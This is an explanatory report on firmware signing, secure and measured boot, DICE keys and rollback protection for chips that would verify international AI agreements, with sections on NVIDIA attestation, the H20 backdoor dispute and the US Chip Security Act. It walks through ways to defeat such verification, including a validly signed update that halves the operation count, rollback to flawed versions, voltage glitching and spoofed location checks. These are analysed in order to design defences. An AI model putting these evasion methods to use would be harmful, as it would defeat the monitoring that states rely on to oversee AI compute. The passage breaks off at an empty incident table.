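# Firmware Signing and Reproducible Builds for Treaty Verification Hardware

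## What firmware does in a verification device and why its signer matters

Firmware signing is a security practice in which a device runs new low-level software only if an authorised party has signed it. Makers of phones, servers and network equipment use it to keep tampered updates off their products. Under proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), it would also have to protect the evidence that states are complying. States might promise to keep AI training runs below a certain size, for example, and each would want evidence that its rivals were keeping the promise. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) find in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some of this evidence could come from security features inside AI chips and some from separate monitoring devices attached to them. In both cases, firmware turns raw measurements into a report,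 so anyone who can replace the firmware can change the report without altering the hardware.

The party under monitoring is the prover, and the party that wants evidence of compliance is the verifier.

### Firmware, hashes, signatures and attestation

The US standards agency NIST describes firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. In an electricity meter, for example, the firmware converts a voltage reading into watts, so different firmware could make the same meter halve every figure it reports.

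A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, which can be written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Two inspectors can confirm that they hold identical firmware by comparing those characters over the phone.

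A public-key signature depends on two numbers, a signing key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer computes a signature from the signing key and the hash of a file. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A device that holds its manufacturer's public key can therefore hash a downloaded file and reject it if the signature does not match. A successful check shows that someone with the signing key signed exactly these bytes, but it does not show what the bytes do.

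Such checks start from a root of trust, a component that others must rely on because nothing checks it. One example is a start-up program, fixed in read-only memory at the factory, that checks the next program. Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* counts the cryptographic keys stored with a server's start-up firmware as part of its "Root of Trust for Update". An attacker who replaces the stored public key with their own can sign updates that the server will accept.

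Attestation is a signed statement by a device about the firmware and settings it is running. The device might use a private key that never leaves the hardware to sign a message containing its firmware's hash, and the verifier would check that hash against a list of approved versions. The internet standards body's description of this process, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), calls the statement "Evidence" and the approved values "Reference Values".

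### The flexHEG design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed set of security additions to AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions passing in both directions, check them against a claim or a rule, and sign the result. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the device's secrets, including the private key it uses to sign claims. The mechanism can also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses.

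Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, add to the list a secure mechanism for updating the guarantee processor's firmware and an "interlock" on the AI chip's data path, which lets the guarantee processor observe the chip without requiring trust in the chip's internal workings. They compare the whole system to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far a car had travelled.

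None of this exists yet in a form that a treaty could use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies on-chip metering of computation, including flexHEGs, as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention a flexHEG prototype, but it relies on power measurements taken outside the chip. Ansari also observes that a single guarantee processor is easier to harden physically than security circuits scattered across a chip, but creates a single point of failure. An attacker trying to subvert the system through an update would therefore have only one program to replace.

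A flexHEG can report how a chip is used, or it can enforce a ruleset. When it reports, the prover sends the verifier a signed claim, such as that a training run took fewer than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). The claim can leave out the exact count and everything about the model. When it enforces, the guarantee processor blocks any workload that breaks the rules. Petrie and Aarne show that the two uses place different demands on the hardware and on updates:

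| | Reporting use | Enforcing a ruleset |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Must show that someone tampered | Must disable the chip before the tampering succeeds |
| Updates | Can be voluntary, since the attestation identifies the guarantees in force | Cannot be voluntary, since an owner could decline stricter rules |
| Effect of a malicious update | False statements | Limits vanish, or lawful work stops |

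Verification devices need firmware updates because AI methods change quickly, and a rule written for one generation of models may not cover the next. Petrie and Aarne therefore make it a design goal that the guarantees can change if and only if enough parties, named in advance, have authorised the change. The "only if" keeps out unapproved updates, and the "if" prevents a manufacturer or a single state from blocking a repair that everyone else wants.

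In their pseudocode for the check, the device hashes the new firmware, checks the accompanying signatures, ignores any from unknown or repeated signers, and accepts the file once it has counted k valid ones (k-of-n approval). An accepted update can change the list of signers or the value of k, so one malicious update could make its author the only authorized signer of all later updates.

### From source code to a running device

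A firmware update passes through nine steps, and an attacker gains something different at each.

1. Source. Programmers write the code that counts, checks and reports. A malicious programmer can plant a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, and every honest step afterwards helps to deliver it. SLSA, a framework for securing the path by which software reaches its users, warns that controls on writing and reviewing code likely cannot stop a producer who intends harm.
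2. Build. A compiler turns the source into a binary, the file of machine instructions that devices run. Control of the build computer allows an attacker to add instructions that appear in no source file. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* cites the software company SolarWinds, where an implant on the build platform injected malicious behaviour during each build.
3. Review. The approvers read the source and test the binary. An attacker who deceives them obtains genuine signatures on harmful code. Reviewers who cannot tie the binary to the source may approve one program and sign another.
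4. Signing. With enough stolen signing keys an attacker can ignore the first three steps, write firmware from scratch and have every device accept it.
5. Distribution. The signed file travels to data centres by network or by hand. At Codecov, another of the cases that SLSA lists, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to a location from which users downloaded directly. A device that checks signatures would reject an altered file, but whoever controls delivery can still withhold a repair, or send one site a different signed version.
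6. Installation. The device checks the signatures and stores the new firmware. An attacker may offer it an older version, validly signed at the time, whose flaws have since become public.
7. Boot. The device checks its firmware again when it starts. Someone with physical access can disturb the supply voltage at the moment of the check. Petrie and Aarne call this the most common physical attack on secure boot, and on an unprotected device it lets unsigned firmware run.
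8. Attestation. The device signs its statement. A thief who has extracted its private key can sign any statement at all, on any computer.
9. Expiry. Some designs make firmware lapse unless the owner renews it; Petrie and colleagues suggest three months as an example. An attacker who can prevent renewal can shut down working chips, and one who can slow the device's clock can keep obsolete firmware alive.

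These attacks differ greatly in scale. Glitching the voltage or extracting a key compromises one device at a time. That may be enough to steal a model, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that escaping a limit on chip use might require modifying thousands or millions of accelerators (the chips that do the heavy computation). A bad update with valid signatures reaches all of them through the normal update channel without breaking any seals.

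### A counter that skips half the operations

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and the prover trains a model with 1.6 × 10²⁶. The cap is ten times the threshold that Ansari cites from the European Union's AI Act, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

In the counting scheme that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each interlock keeps a log with one entry for its own accelerator and one for every other accelerator that contributed to the data it holds. It attaches this log to everything it sends. The receiving interlock copies new entries into its own log and keeps the higher count when both logs list the same accelerator. Adding up the entries at the end gives the total for the run, with no operation counted twice.

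Suppose the approvers sign an update that makes the counter advance only on every second operation. Some of them may be complicit, or all of them may have missed the change. Each log entry is then half the true count, and the total is recorded as 0.8 × 10²⁶.

Every check then passes. The signatures match the update's hash because the approvers signed that exact file, and the start-up check passes for the same reason. The device signs the attestation with its genuine private key, so that signature is valid, and the firmware hash in the attestation is on the verifier's list of approved versions. The claim of "less than 10²⁶" matches the device's own count, but no check compares that count with the work the chips did. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that a verifier may judge one component on the assumption that lower-layer firmware reports accurately on it. If the device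 enforced the cap instead of reporting on it, the run could continue to just under 2 × 10²⁶ before it stopped.

The altered version does not need to reach every device. If the work is spread evenly and a fraction f of the accelerators run the altered version, the reported total is 1 − f/2 times the true total. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would be reported as below the cap if f exceeded one third.

A careful reader of the source code could find the changed line, provided that the binary was built from that source. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from outside the counter. Petrie and colleagues propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre's declared workloads must add up to its total capacity. Halved counts would leave half the capacity unexplained, so the update would also have to report false idle time, which power meter readings could contradict. For example, if 50,000 accelerators each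 sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the true run keeps them busy for 74 days, while the declared run needs only 37.

The prover could reply that its software was inefficient. To rebut that, the verifier would need to know how fast the declared workload should run and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list this among the open research problems. They also suggest re-running random segments of the training on trusted chips, and tapping the network to check whether the traffic between chips fits the declared workload. Re-running requires further tests, because a prover might fabricate records of a computation it never performed.

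These cross-checks all depend on who controls the second instrument. A power sensor that feeds its readings to the same guarantee processor adds little, because an update that halves the reported operation count can also halve the reported watts. The sensor needs firmware that the same signers cannot replace by themselves.

### Three adversaries

The most familiar worry is that the prover hides violations. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees worked on modifications that let cars pass tests they should have failed. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a similar task. Petrie and Aarne distinguish a state that cheats covertly, and needs the evidence to keep looking clean, from one that openly abandons the agreement and wants its chips free of restrictions. The miscounting update suits the covert cheat, while a state that has left the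 agreement would have more use for a flaw that disables enforcement on all its chips.

The prover also fears that the verifier might spy on it or sabotage its work. A guarantee processor sees the data of some of the most valuable AI models in the world, and malicious firmware could leak some of it. Such firmware could also introduce small, unpredictable errors into training, which Petrie and Aarne liken to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Baker and colleagues recommend guarding against hidden functions in monitoring devices with simple, openly published designs, physical scans of the finished hardware, and strict limits on what the devices may transmit. The transmission limits would make spying harder but do less against sabotage, which doesn't require sending anything out. A hardware scan also cannot show what firmware will be installed later.

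The government of the country where the manufacturer is based could also press the company to conceal that government's own violations, or to spy on and disrupt everyone else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. These episodes are evidence that such suspicion lasts, whatever the truth about each standard. They also suggest that rival states will not trust a manufacturer's assurances, and on ordinary devices the manufacturer holds the signing key.

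Giving that signing key to someone else only changes who has to trust the signer. The verifier has no reason to believe the reports if the prover alone signs the firmware, while a prover that accepts firmware signed only by the verifier is letting a rival's code into its data centres. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several states to approve each update. For states that cannot agree even on a common chip, they suggest passing everything through two processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if the outputs differ.

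## Secure boot, measured boot and rollback protection

A signature protects a device only if the device checks it before running the code, and the program that does the checking could itself have been replaced. Designers therefore start from a small program that nobody can change and have each program check the next. Secure boot blocks any program that fails the check, while measured boot runs every program and records its hash for a verifier to inspect later.

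### From power-on to running firmware

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the processor begins in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can update after manufacture. At that point the hardware lets the processor read the rest of memory as data but execute only the ROM program. The ROM program then takes five steps:

1. It loads the manifest of the next program, a header that gives the program's location, its signatures and the public key that should verify them.
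2. It looks for that key among those that the manufacturer wrote into one-time-programmable memory, where a bit can change once and never change back. If no stored key matches, start-up fails.
3. It hashes the program, together with any conditions that the signer attached.
4. It checks the signatures against the hash. One relies on elliptic curves and the other, which a setting can switch off, on a method meant to withstand quantum computers.
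5. It makes the memory that holds the program executable and jumps to it.

The second program checks the third the same way, but with the keys of the chip's current owner instead of the manufacturer's. If the first copy of the second program fails its check, the ROM program can use a spare copy. If no copy passes, the device does not start.

The conditions in step 3 let a signer tie firmware to particular device identities, so that all other devices reject it. This is useful for testing a repair on ten machines. It matters for a treaty because signers could also produce a version that only one data centre can run, which inspectors would never find on devices elsewhere.

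Caliptra, another open design, whose contributors include AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA, stores less on the chip. In revision 2.0 of the specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), the chip's fuses hold only a 48-byte hash of the vendor's list of keys. The firmware file carries the keys, which can take up 2,592 bytes each, and the ROM program checks them against the hash before using them. The procedure requires two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the chip's owner. If the owner burns a hash of their own key into the fuses, the chip refuses firmware signed by the vendor alone. In a treaty the owner would usually be the prover, so neither signature would come from the verifier.

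The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, likewise requires an unchangeable first stage that authenticates the next one. Some researchers go further and try to prove that start-up code is correct, as with *FVCARE* (2023), a framework for small embedded chips. *FVCARE* took 0.02 seconds on a small desktop computer to check 1 KB of the hash computation. The framework simplified the attestation protocol before checking it, so this figure can't be used to estimate the effort needed for a whole boot program.

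### Measured boot

A device with measured boot has a register, R, that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend it, by the rule

R_new = H(R_old || H(code))

where H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. Each program hashes the next one and extends the register before handing over control, so a malicious program cannot prevent its own hash from going in. The final value depends on every program that ran and on their order.

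In this example, a toy hash H(n) is the remainder when n² is divided by 997, written with three digits. Each program is a three-digit number whose digits each stand for one byte. The register starts at 000. In the altered run, someone has changed the last byte of the second program from 3 to 6.

| Stage | Genuine code | H(code) | R after the stage | Altered code | H(code) | R after the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
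| 1. Loader | 412 | 254 | 708 | 412 | 254 | 708 |
| 2. Monitor | 773 | 326 | 560 | 776 | 985 | 963 |
| 3. Counter | 230 | 059 | 220 | 230 | 059 | 852 |

In the second row, for instance, the genuine register becomes H(708326) = 560. The third program is the same in both runs, but the final values are 220 and 852. A forger could defeat the toy hash in seconds, because 224 has the same hash as 773. Caliptra's registers use a 384-bit hash, for which nobody knows how to find such a substitute or a further entry that would return an altered register to the expected value.

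To get a report, the verifier sends the device a nonce, a fresh random number. The device signs the nonce together with the register values, which shows that the report is new, and also sends a log of the entries. The verifier replays the log through the formula, checks that the result matches the reported value, and compares each entry with the reference values for approved firmware. The log needs no protection because a false log would not reproduce the register value.

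No earlier program exists to measure the first one. *The Dasharo Path to HSI-3*, in which the firmware company 3mdeb describes bringing these checks to two laptop models, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. On those laptops, an Intel hardware feature called Boot Guard checks and measures the first program before it runs. Without such hardware support, a malicious first program could record the hash of a genuine file while running a different one, or leave part of the code unmeasured. *BootKeeper* (2019) presents a tool that searches firmware images for both problems. The evaluation used two real firmware projects, SeaBIOS and EDK II, and one purpose-built malicious image.

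Mismatches can also have innocent causes. 3mdeb's engineers at first got the wrong value because a hardware setting had changed between Boot Guard's measurement and the firmware's recalculation. Older versions of two standard checking tools then falsely reported a mismatch. A treaty would need a procedure for investigating a failed comparison before anyone treated it as a violation.

### DICE: keys that depend on the code

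If the firmware could read the device's permanent private key, malicious firmware could sign a report containing the hash of the genuine version. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard, prevents this by giving different code different keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines a value that the device derives from two inputs, a secret unique to the device and the hash of the first code it measures:

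derived secret = F(device secret, H(first code))

Here F is a one-way function, so nobody can recover the device secret from its output. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes the order of events after a reset. The device measures the first changeable program, computes the derived secret, locks the device secret away until the next reset, and only then passes the derived secret to the program. An altered program therefore receives a different secret and cannot compute the one meant for the genuine program.

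Later stages repeat the step. In Caliptra, the first firmware program mixes its own secret with the hash of the main firmware, derives a new key pair, and signs a certificate containing the new public key and the hash. It passes on only the new secret. Altered firmware still gets a valid certificate, but one with the hash of the altered code, which the verifier sees when it follows the certificates from the manufacturer down to the running firmware. Caliptra starts up and generates this chain in under 200 milliseconds, on a quarter of a square millimetre of silicon. *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) attributes DICE's popularity to its simplicity and notes that a formally proven implementation exists.

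Legitimate updates also change the keys, which makes secrets locked to the device's old state unreadable. Caliptra can compute the public key that will apply after a restart, so the device can lock its secrets to the new state before restarting. A guarantee processor that protected its operation counts this way would need a similar mechanism, or every update would make the counts unreadable.

All of this depends on nobody having a copy of the device secret. Flashbots' *ZTEE* points out that if a factory generates the secret outside the chip and writes it in, whoever generated it can keep a copy and impersonate the device. Caliptra partly remedies this by letting the owner add fresh randomness on site, which gives the chip a new identity that cannot be derived from the factory secret alone. The owner must record the new identity at installation and make sure that no impostor answers in the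 chip's place. Under a treaty, the verifier would want to witness this step, because the prover could gain from an impostor.

### Who publishes the reference values

NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), which many AI developers use as accelerators, already produce attestation reports as part of confidential computing, a feature that hides a customer's data from the data centre's operator. NVIDIA has published only part of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the feature works on the H100 GPU from driver code, patents and intercepted messages. The GPU derives the key that signs reports by combining a secret burned into its fuses with measurements of its firmware, much as in DICE. Each report contains 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration.

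The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads the matching reference values. NVIDIA generates these values when it builds the driver and firmware, signs them, and hosts them on a server that it describes as a "single, authoritative source". According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the comparison can run on the company's remote service or in a program on the customer's side. Another NVIDIA service reports whether the certificate behind a set of reference values is still valid. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists results for the match, the nonce, the status of the certificates, and whether secure boot and debugging are on.

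The newer Blackwell GPUs withhold the keys for a confidential session until the chain of attestation has passed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Whoever publishes the reference values is in effect a second signing authority. Suppose five states must jointly sign the firmware of a treaty device, but a single company publishes the list of acceptable hashes. If the company adds an old version with a known flaw, verifiers will accept devices that run it. If it removes the current version or revokes a certificate, every compliant device fails inspection, although nothing on the devices has changed. The company cannot make a device run unsigned code, but it decides which devices pass inspection. A treaty that divides the power to sign firmware would also have to divide the power to publish reference values.

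Using a different verifier does not necessarily help. Intel offers its own attestation service for machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA's service still checks the GPU, using NVIDIA's values. Treaty verifiers could keep their own copies of the list of values and watch for changes, since a wiki of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows how anyone can query it. They could not recompute the values from source code, because most of the relevant firmware is closed, as Gu and colleagues found. They could therefore confirm that a GPU runs a particular file, but they would not know what the file does.

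The publisher also decides which measurements to leave out of the reference values. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the list for its network devices includes only measurements that affect security. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* restricts another list to values that stay the same across machines and configurations. That makes sense for a supplier with thousands of customers, but in a treaty device the ruleset may itself be a configuration file. If the reference values did not cover it, two devices with identical firmware and different limits would both pass.

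Provers may also object to the service. NVIDIA states that it collects internet addresses and unique GPU identities when providing it, and a state may not want a foreign company to know where its chips are.

### Rollback counters and revoked keys

Rollback protection blocks old firmware that still has a valid signature. The signed file contains a security version number, and the device's fuses store the minimum allowed. Caliptra rejects firmware whose number is below that minimum. The minimum can only rise because nobody can restore a burned fuse.

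The counter can rise only a limited number of times. Caliptra requires room for at least 64 values, which would last five years and four months at one increase a month. The CHIPS Alliance therefore expects manufacturers to use the counter sparingly. Successive releases may share a security version number, and the device will accept any release with that number. If an update tightened a ruleset without raising the number, the prover could undo the change by reinstalling the previous release.

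Rollback protection also depends on who controls the minimum version. In OpenTitan, the owner's software sends the request that raises the minimum for the owner's firmware, so a prover could keep a flawed version usable by never sending it. Caliptra has a fuse that turns off its rollback protection, for manufacturers who handle rollback elsewhere. Its certificates reflect the fuse's state and include the stored minimum, so a verifier can insist on acceptable values for both. Making the prover install newer firmware requires a separate mechanism, such as an expiring licence.

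A version counter does not protect against someone who has stolen the signing key, because they can sign firmware with any version number. Devices therefore hold several public keys and can mark some of them as revoked. OpenTitan has four key slots for each signature type. Its developers acknowledge that revocation protects only devices made after a theft is discovered, because the factory marks the stolen key as invalid during manufacture. Caliptra lets chips already in use revoke keys by burning more fuses. It supports four elliptic-curve keys and up to 32 keys of one quantum-resistant type.

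An attacker who could use the revocation command to revoke every key would leave a chip unable to accept any firmware. Caliptra requires chip makers to restrict who may burn the fuses that revoke keys, but lets them choose how. A treaty could give this power to the approvers who sign updates, though they would then need a way to revoke a key belonging to one of them.

Revoking a key also blocks all the good firmware it signed. Personal computers have a narrower tool, a list of forbidden files and signatures. *Preventing Malicious Modifications to Firmware Using Hardware Root of Trust (HRoT)* (Podder, 2025) gives the example of GRUB2, a program that loads operating systems, where a flaw let attackers bypass secure boot and run malicious code. Manufacturers can add the affected versions to the list, but Podder considers this only a partial remedy. Each computer also remains exposed until it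 receives the new list.

### Fault injection against the signature check

A signature check relies on a physical circuit to produce a yes-or-no result, however strong the cryptography is. Fault injection makes the circuit skip an instruction or misread a result at that moment, so a bad signature passes. Caliptra's threat model covers faults caused by voltage glitches, clock disturbances, electromagnetic pulses and light.

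Petrie and Aarne note that the usual defence is to repeat important steps several times, in series or in parallel, and look for inconsistencies. Designers also represent "valid" by a long bit pattern instead of a single bit, so that one flipped bit cannot turn failure into success. Sensors can detect abnormal operating conditions and reset the chip.

Repeating a check can make it much harder to glitch past. Suppose a glitch gets past one check once in a thousand attempts and the attacker can try once a second. The attacker would need about 17 minutes on average to defeat a single check, nearly 12 days to defeat two independent checks, and about 32 years to defeat three. Real checks are less independent, since an attacker who has found the right timing for one can often reuse it on the next. Caliptra's designers also assume that someone in the supply chain has essentially unlimited time to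 glitch a chip, and a prover with a treaty device in its own data centre could have as much time unless the enclosure detected the attempt.

Even if a glitch gets unsigned code past the signature check, measured boot still records the code's hash in the register, and with DICE that hash still changes the keys. To deceive a verifier, the attacker would also have to corrupt the measurement or extract the device secret.

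### Why a treaty device needs both

| | Secure boot | Measured boot |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned firmware | Does not start | Runs, and its hash appears in the report |
| Old signed version with a known flaw | Starts, unless the rollback counter or a revocation blocks it | Runs, and the report identifies the version |
| New signed version with a hidden flaw | Starts | Matches the reference values |
| Evidence for a distant verifier | None | A signed report |
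| Whom the parties must trust | The firmware's signers | The publisher of the reference values and the certifier of device keys |

If a device has only secure boot, it may be running the right firmware, but a verifier in another country has to take the prover's word for it. Measured boot provides evidence of what the device is running but doesn't stop the prover from loading other firmware. The prospect of a failed report might deter a state that wants to look compliant, but a state that had decided to abandon the agreement could load firmware that enforces no limits and ignore the report.

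Some attacks call for both measured boot and rollback protection. Suppose that version B of the firmware has a flaw that lets the operator pause the operation counter, and that versions A and C do not. A data centre running A installs B for an afternoon, pauses the counter, and then installs C, all without restarting. A report on the current firmware would show only C. To detect this, Caliptra keeps a second, cumulative register that records every version since power-on, and B cannot erase its own entry. However, switching the power off and on clears the register, and the device then reports a clean start in C. The verifier could request reports so often that B would have no time to run unobserved. It could also make sure that the stored minimum was already above B's security version, so that secure boot would not let B start.

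Secure boot and measured boot both examine code as it loads. An attacker who exploits a flaw in firmware that is already running may therefore leave the recorded hashes unchanged, and Podder regards tampering after start-up as a significant remaining risk. Neither mechanism would stop an approved update that counts only half the operations. Preventing that is up to the people who sign firmware and publish the reference values.

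## Who signs AI-chip firmware today, and how single signers have failed

The maker of a data-centre device is usually the only party that signs its firmware. That worries governments whose AI industries run on another country's chips, and since 2025 officials in Beijing and Washington have argued over what NVIDIA could add to its products through an update. Manufacturers have also lost control of their signatures through theft, carelessness and faulty checks, with no government involved.

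### GPUs, network adapters and management controllers

An H100 GPU contains several small processors with their own firmware, and NVIDIA signs all the firmware that runs on them in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues describe the order in which the processors start, based on a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. On some boards, a separate security chip made by Microchip starts first. That chip and a start-up program inside the GPU both check the firmware of the GPU's own security processor. The processor that manages the rest of the GPU starts next. Its firmware usually comes bundled with NVIDIA's driver, so an operator who installs a routine driver release may also be installing new GPU firmware.

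NVIDIA's certificate authority also issues a certificate for the unique key of each H100, according to Edgeless Systems, a company that sells confidential-computing software. NVIDIA thus signs the firmware, certifies the device that reports on it, and publishes the reference values that the report has to match. A verifier who distrusts NVIDIA has no independent party to check with at any of these steps.

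Network adapters, the cards that connect servers to one another, give customers more control. NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update* covers the company's cards from the ConnectX-4 onwards. The firmware already running on a card accepts a new file only if:

- a key that it recognises has signed the file
- the file is meant for that model of card
- the new firmware also enforces signatures
- the version is not on a list of forbidden ones.

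The file contains the list of forbidden versions and a list of up to eight public keys. A customer who wants to sign with their own keys can replace both lists and sign the result. As in the flexHEG design, one update can therefore change who signs the next one.

A firmware file for these cards can carry two signatures, one made with a 2,048-bit key and the other with a 4,096-bit key, but only so that cards with older and newer firmware can each find one they can check. A treaty would have to specify how many signatures the device requires, because the number on the file reveals little about that. NVIDIA also notes that some security settings leave open an older installation method that needs no signature. If inspectors relied on such cards to measure traffic between chips, they would first have to find out which keys and settings each card had.

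Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely, even when the main processor is off. The server's maker normally signs the BMC's firmware, as Supermicro does for its boards. One server can therefore run firmware signed by NVIDIA on its GPUs and network cards, by AMD or Intel on its main processors, and by a third company on its BMC. These companies do not share control, because each can change its own part without asking the others.

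### The H20 dispute

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could track their users' locations or be shut down remotely. A few weeks earlier, the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling the H20 to China.

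NVIDIA strongly denied that its chips contained backdoors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Neither side produced evidence that an outsider could check. The regulator published no demonstration of a backdoor, and NVIDIA could not easily prove there was none, because most of the relevant firmware is closed.

A full inspection of the H20 would have settled only part of the dispute, because NVIDIA could still have added tracking in the next signed driver release. China's concern about a future update would be reasonable even if the accusation about existing chips was false. CSIS compares the case to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying partly out of concern that the United States could exert control through its software.

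The US government has tried to compel a signer before. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write and sign a version of its iPhone software that would run only on a phone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused. The FBI dropped the case the following month after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never decided whether the order was lawful.

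### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to equip them with a way to detect smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. The Senate bill defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". This definition covers almost any security measure, from a physical lock to a guarantee processor.

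The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the revised text with the original. The committee extended the deadline for chips to have a mechanism from 180 days to one year, and the deadline for a study of stronger mechanisms from one year to two. The revised text says the government "may" require the stronger mechanisms, where the original said "shall", and such a requirement could take about four years to arrive. Rehman also objects that the text lists "periodic" inspections as one option without saying that they must be unannounced, so a site's operator could move incriminating items before the auditors arrived.

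In June, Huizenga offered a fuller version for the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives examples of acceptable mechanisms, including on-site audits, attestations by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips, and "ping-based" location checks that use secure software or firmware.

In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds of the request puts the chip no more than 200 kilometres away. CSIS relays critics' warnings that proxies or artificial delays could fool such checks. A delay makes a chip look farther away, so it cannot make a smuggled chip appear near the server, but it could make a legitimate chip fail. A more serious attacker would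 extract the chip's private key and answer from a computer close to the server. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that methods in which the chip reports its own location are easy to spoof.

Three clauses of the June text bear on who controls firmware:

- The government may not use the law to demand location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Any location check it required would therefore have to work through software or firmware, and the chip's designer would probably sign it.
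- The required mechanisms may vary by region and by buyer. Chips in two countries could then lawfully run different firmware, which would make it harder for a treaty inspector to recognise an illicit version.
- Nothing in the law directs the government to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch.

The last of these clauses limits what this law can make companies do, but it does not stop a company from adding a kill switch voluntarily or under another law. This is weaker than an explicit ban on backdoors, kill switches and spyware, which is how CAIS Action Fund, a supporter of the bill, describes the clause. A Chinese buyer would have little reason to find the clause reassuring.

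Supporters also say that the chip's owner would control the location software. This addresses the fear of spying, but a smuggler who owns a chip could leave the software off. A missing location report would then have to count as a warning sign, yet CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no outside connection. Audits and company attestations are alternatives intended partly for such sites.

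The chip industry opposed the bill before the committee vote. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, rejected mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. Other evidence weakens the claim of infeasibility. In 2025 CSIS estimated that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year, compared with more than $500 million to design a leading AI chip. In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do what the bill asked, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing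 in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

NVIDIA has since moved towards tracking its chips without a legal order. On 30 November 2026 it announced that customers outside the United States who rent out AI computing would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, which can track processors for US government audits. The objection about trust remains and may now be stronger, because these customers have to run tracking software from the company that signs their firmware.

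The Act was close to passage in early December 2026 but was not yet law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the final defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and reports that the final text was expected to be published within days. Beijing had already objected in July, when the three measures first moved towards the defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called that move a new escalation in the two countries' technological rivalry.

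### How single signers have failed

The table lists seven incidents in which a device or computer accepted, or could have accepted, code that its owner had reason to reject. Several of the figures count product models, so the number of machines is much larger.

| Incident | What failed | Reach | Repair | Would a second signer have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
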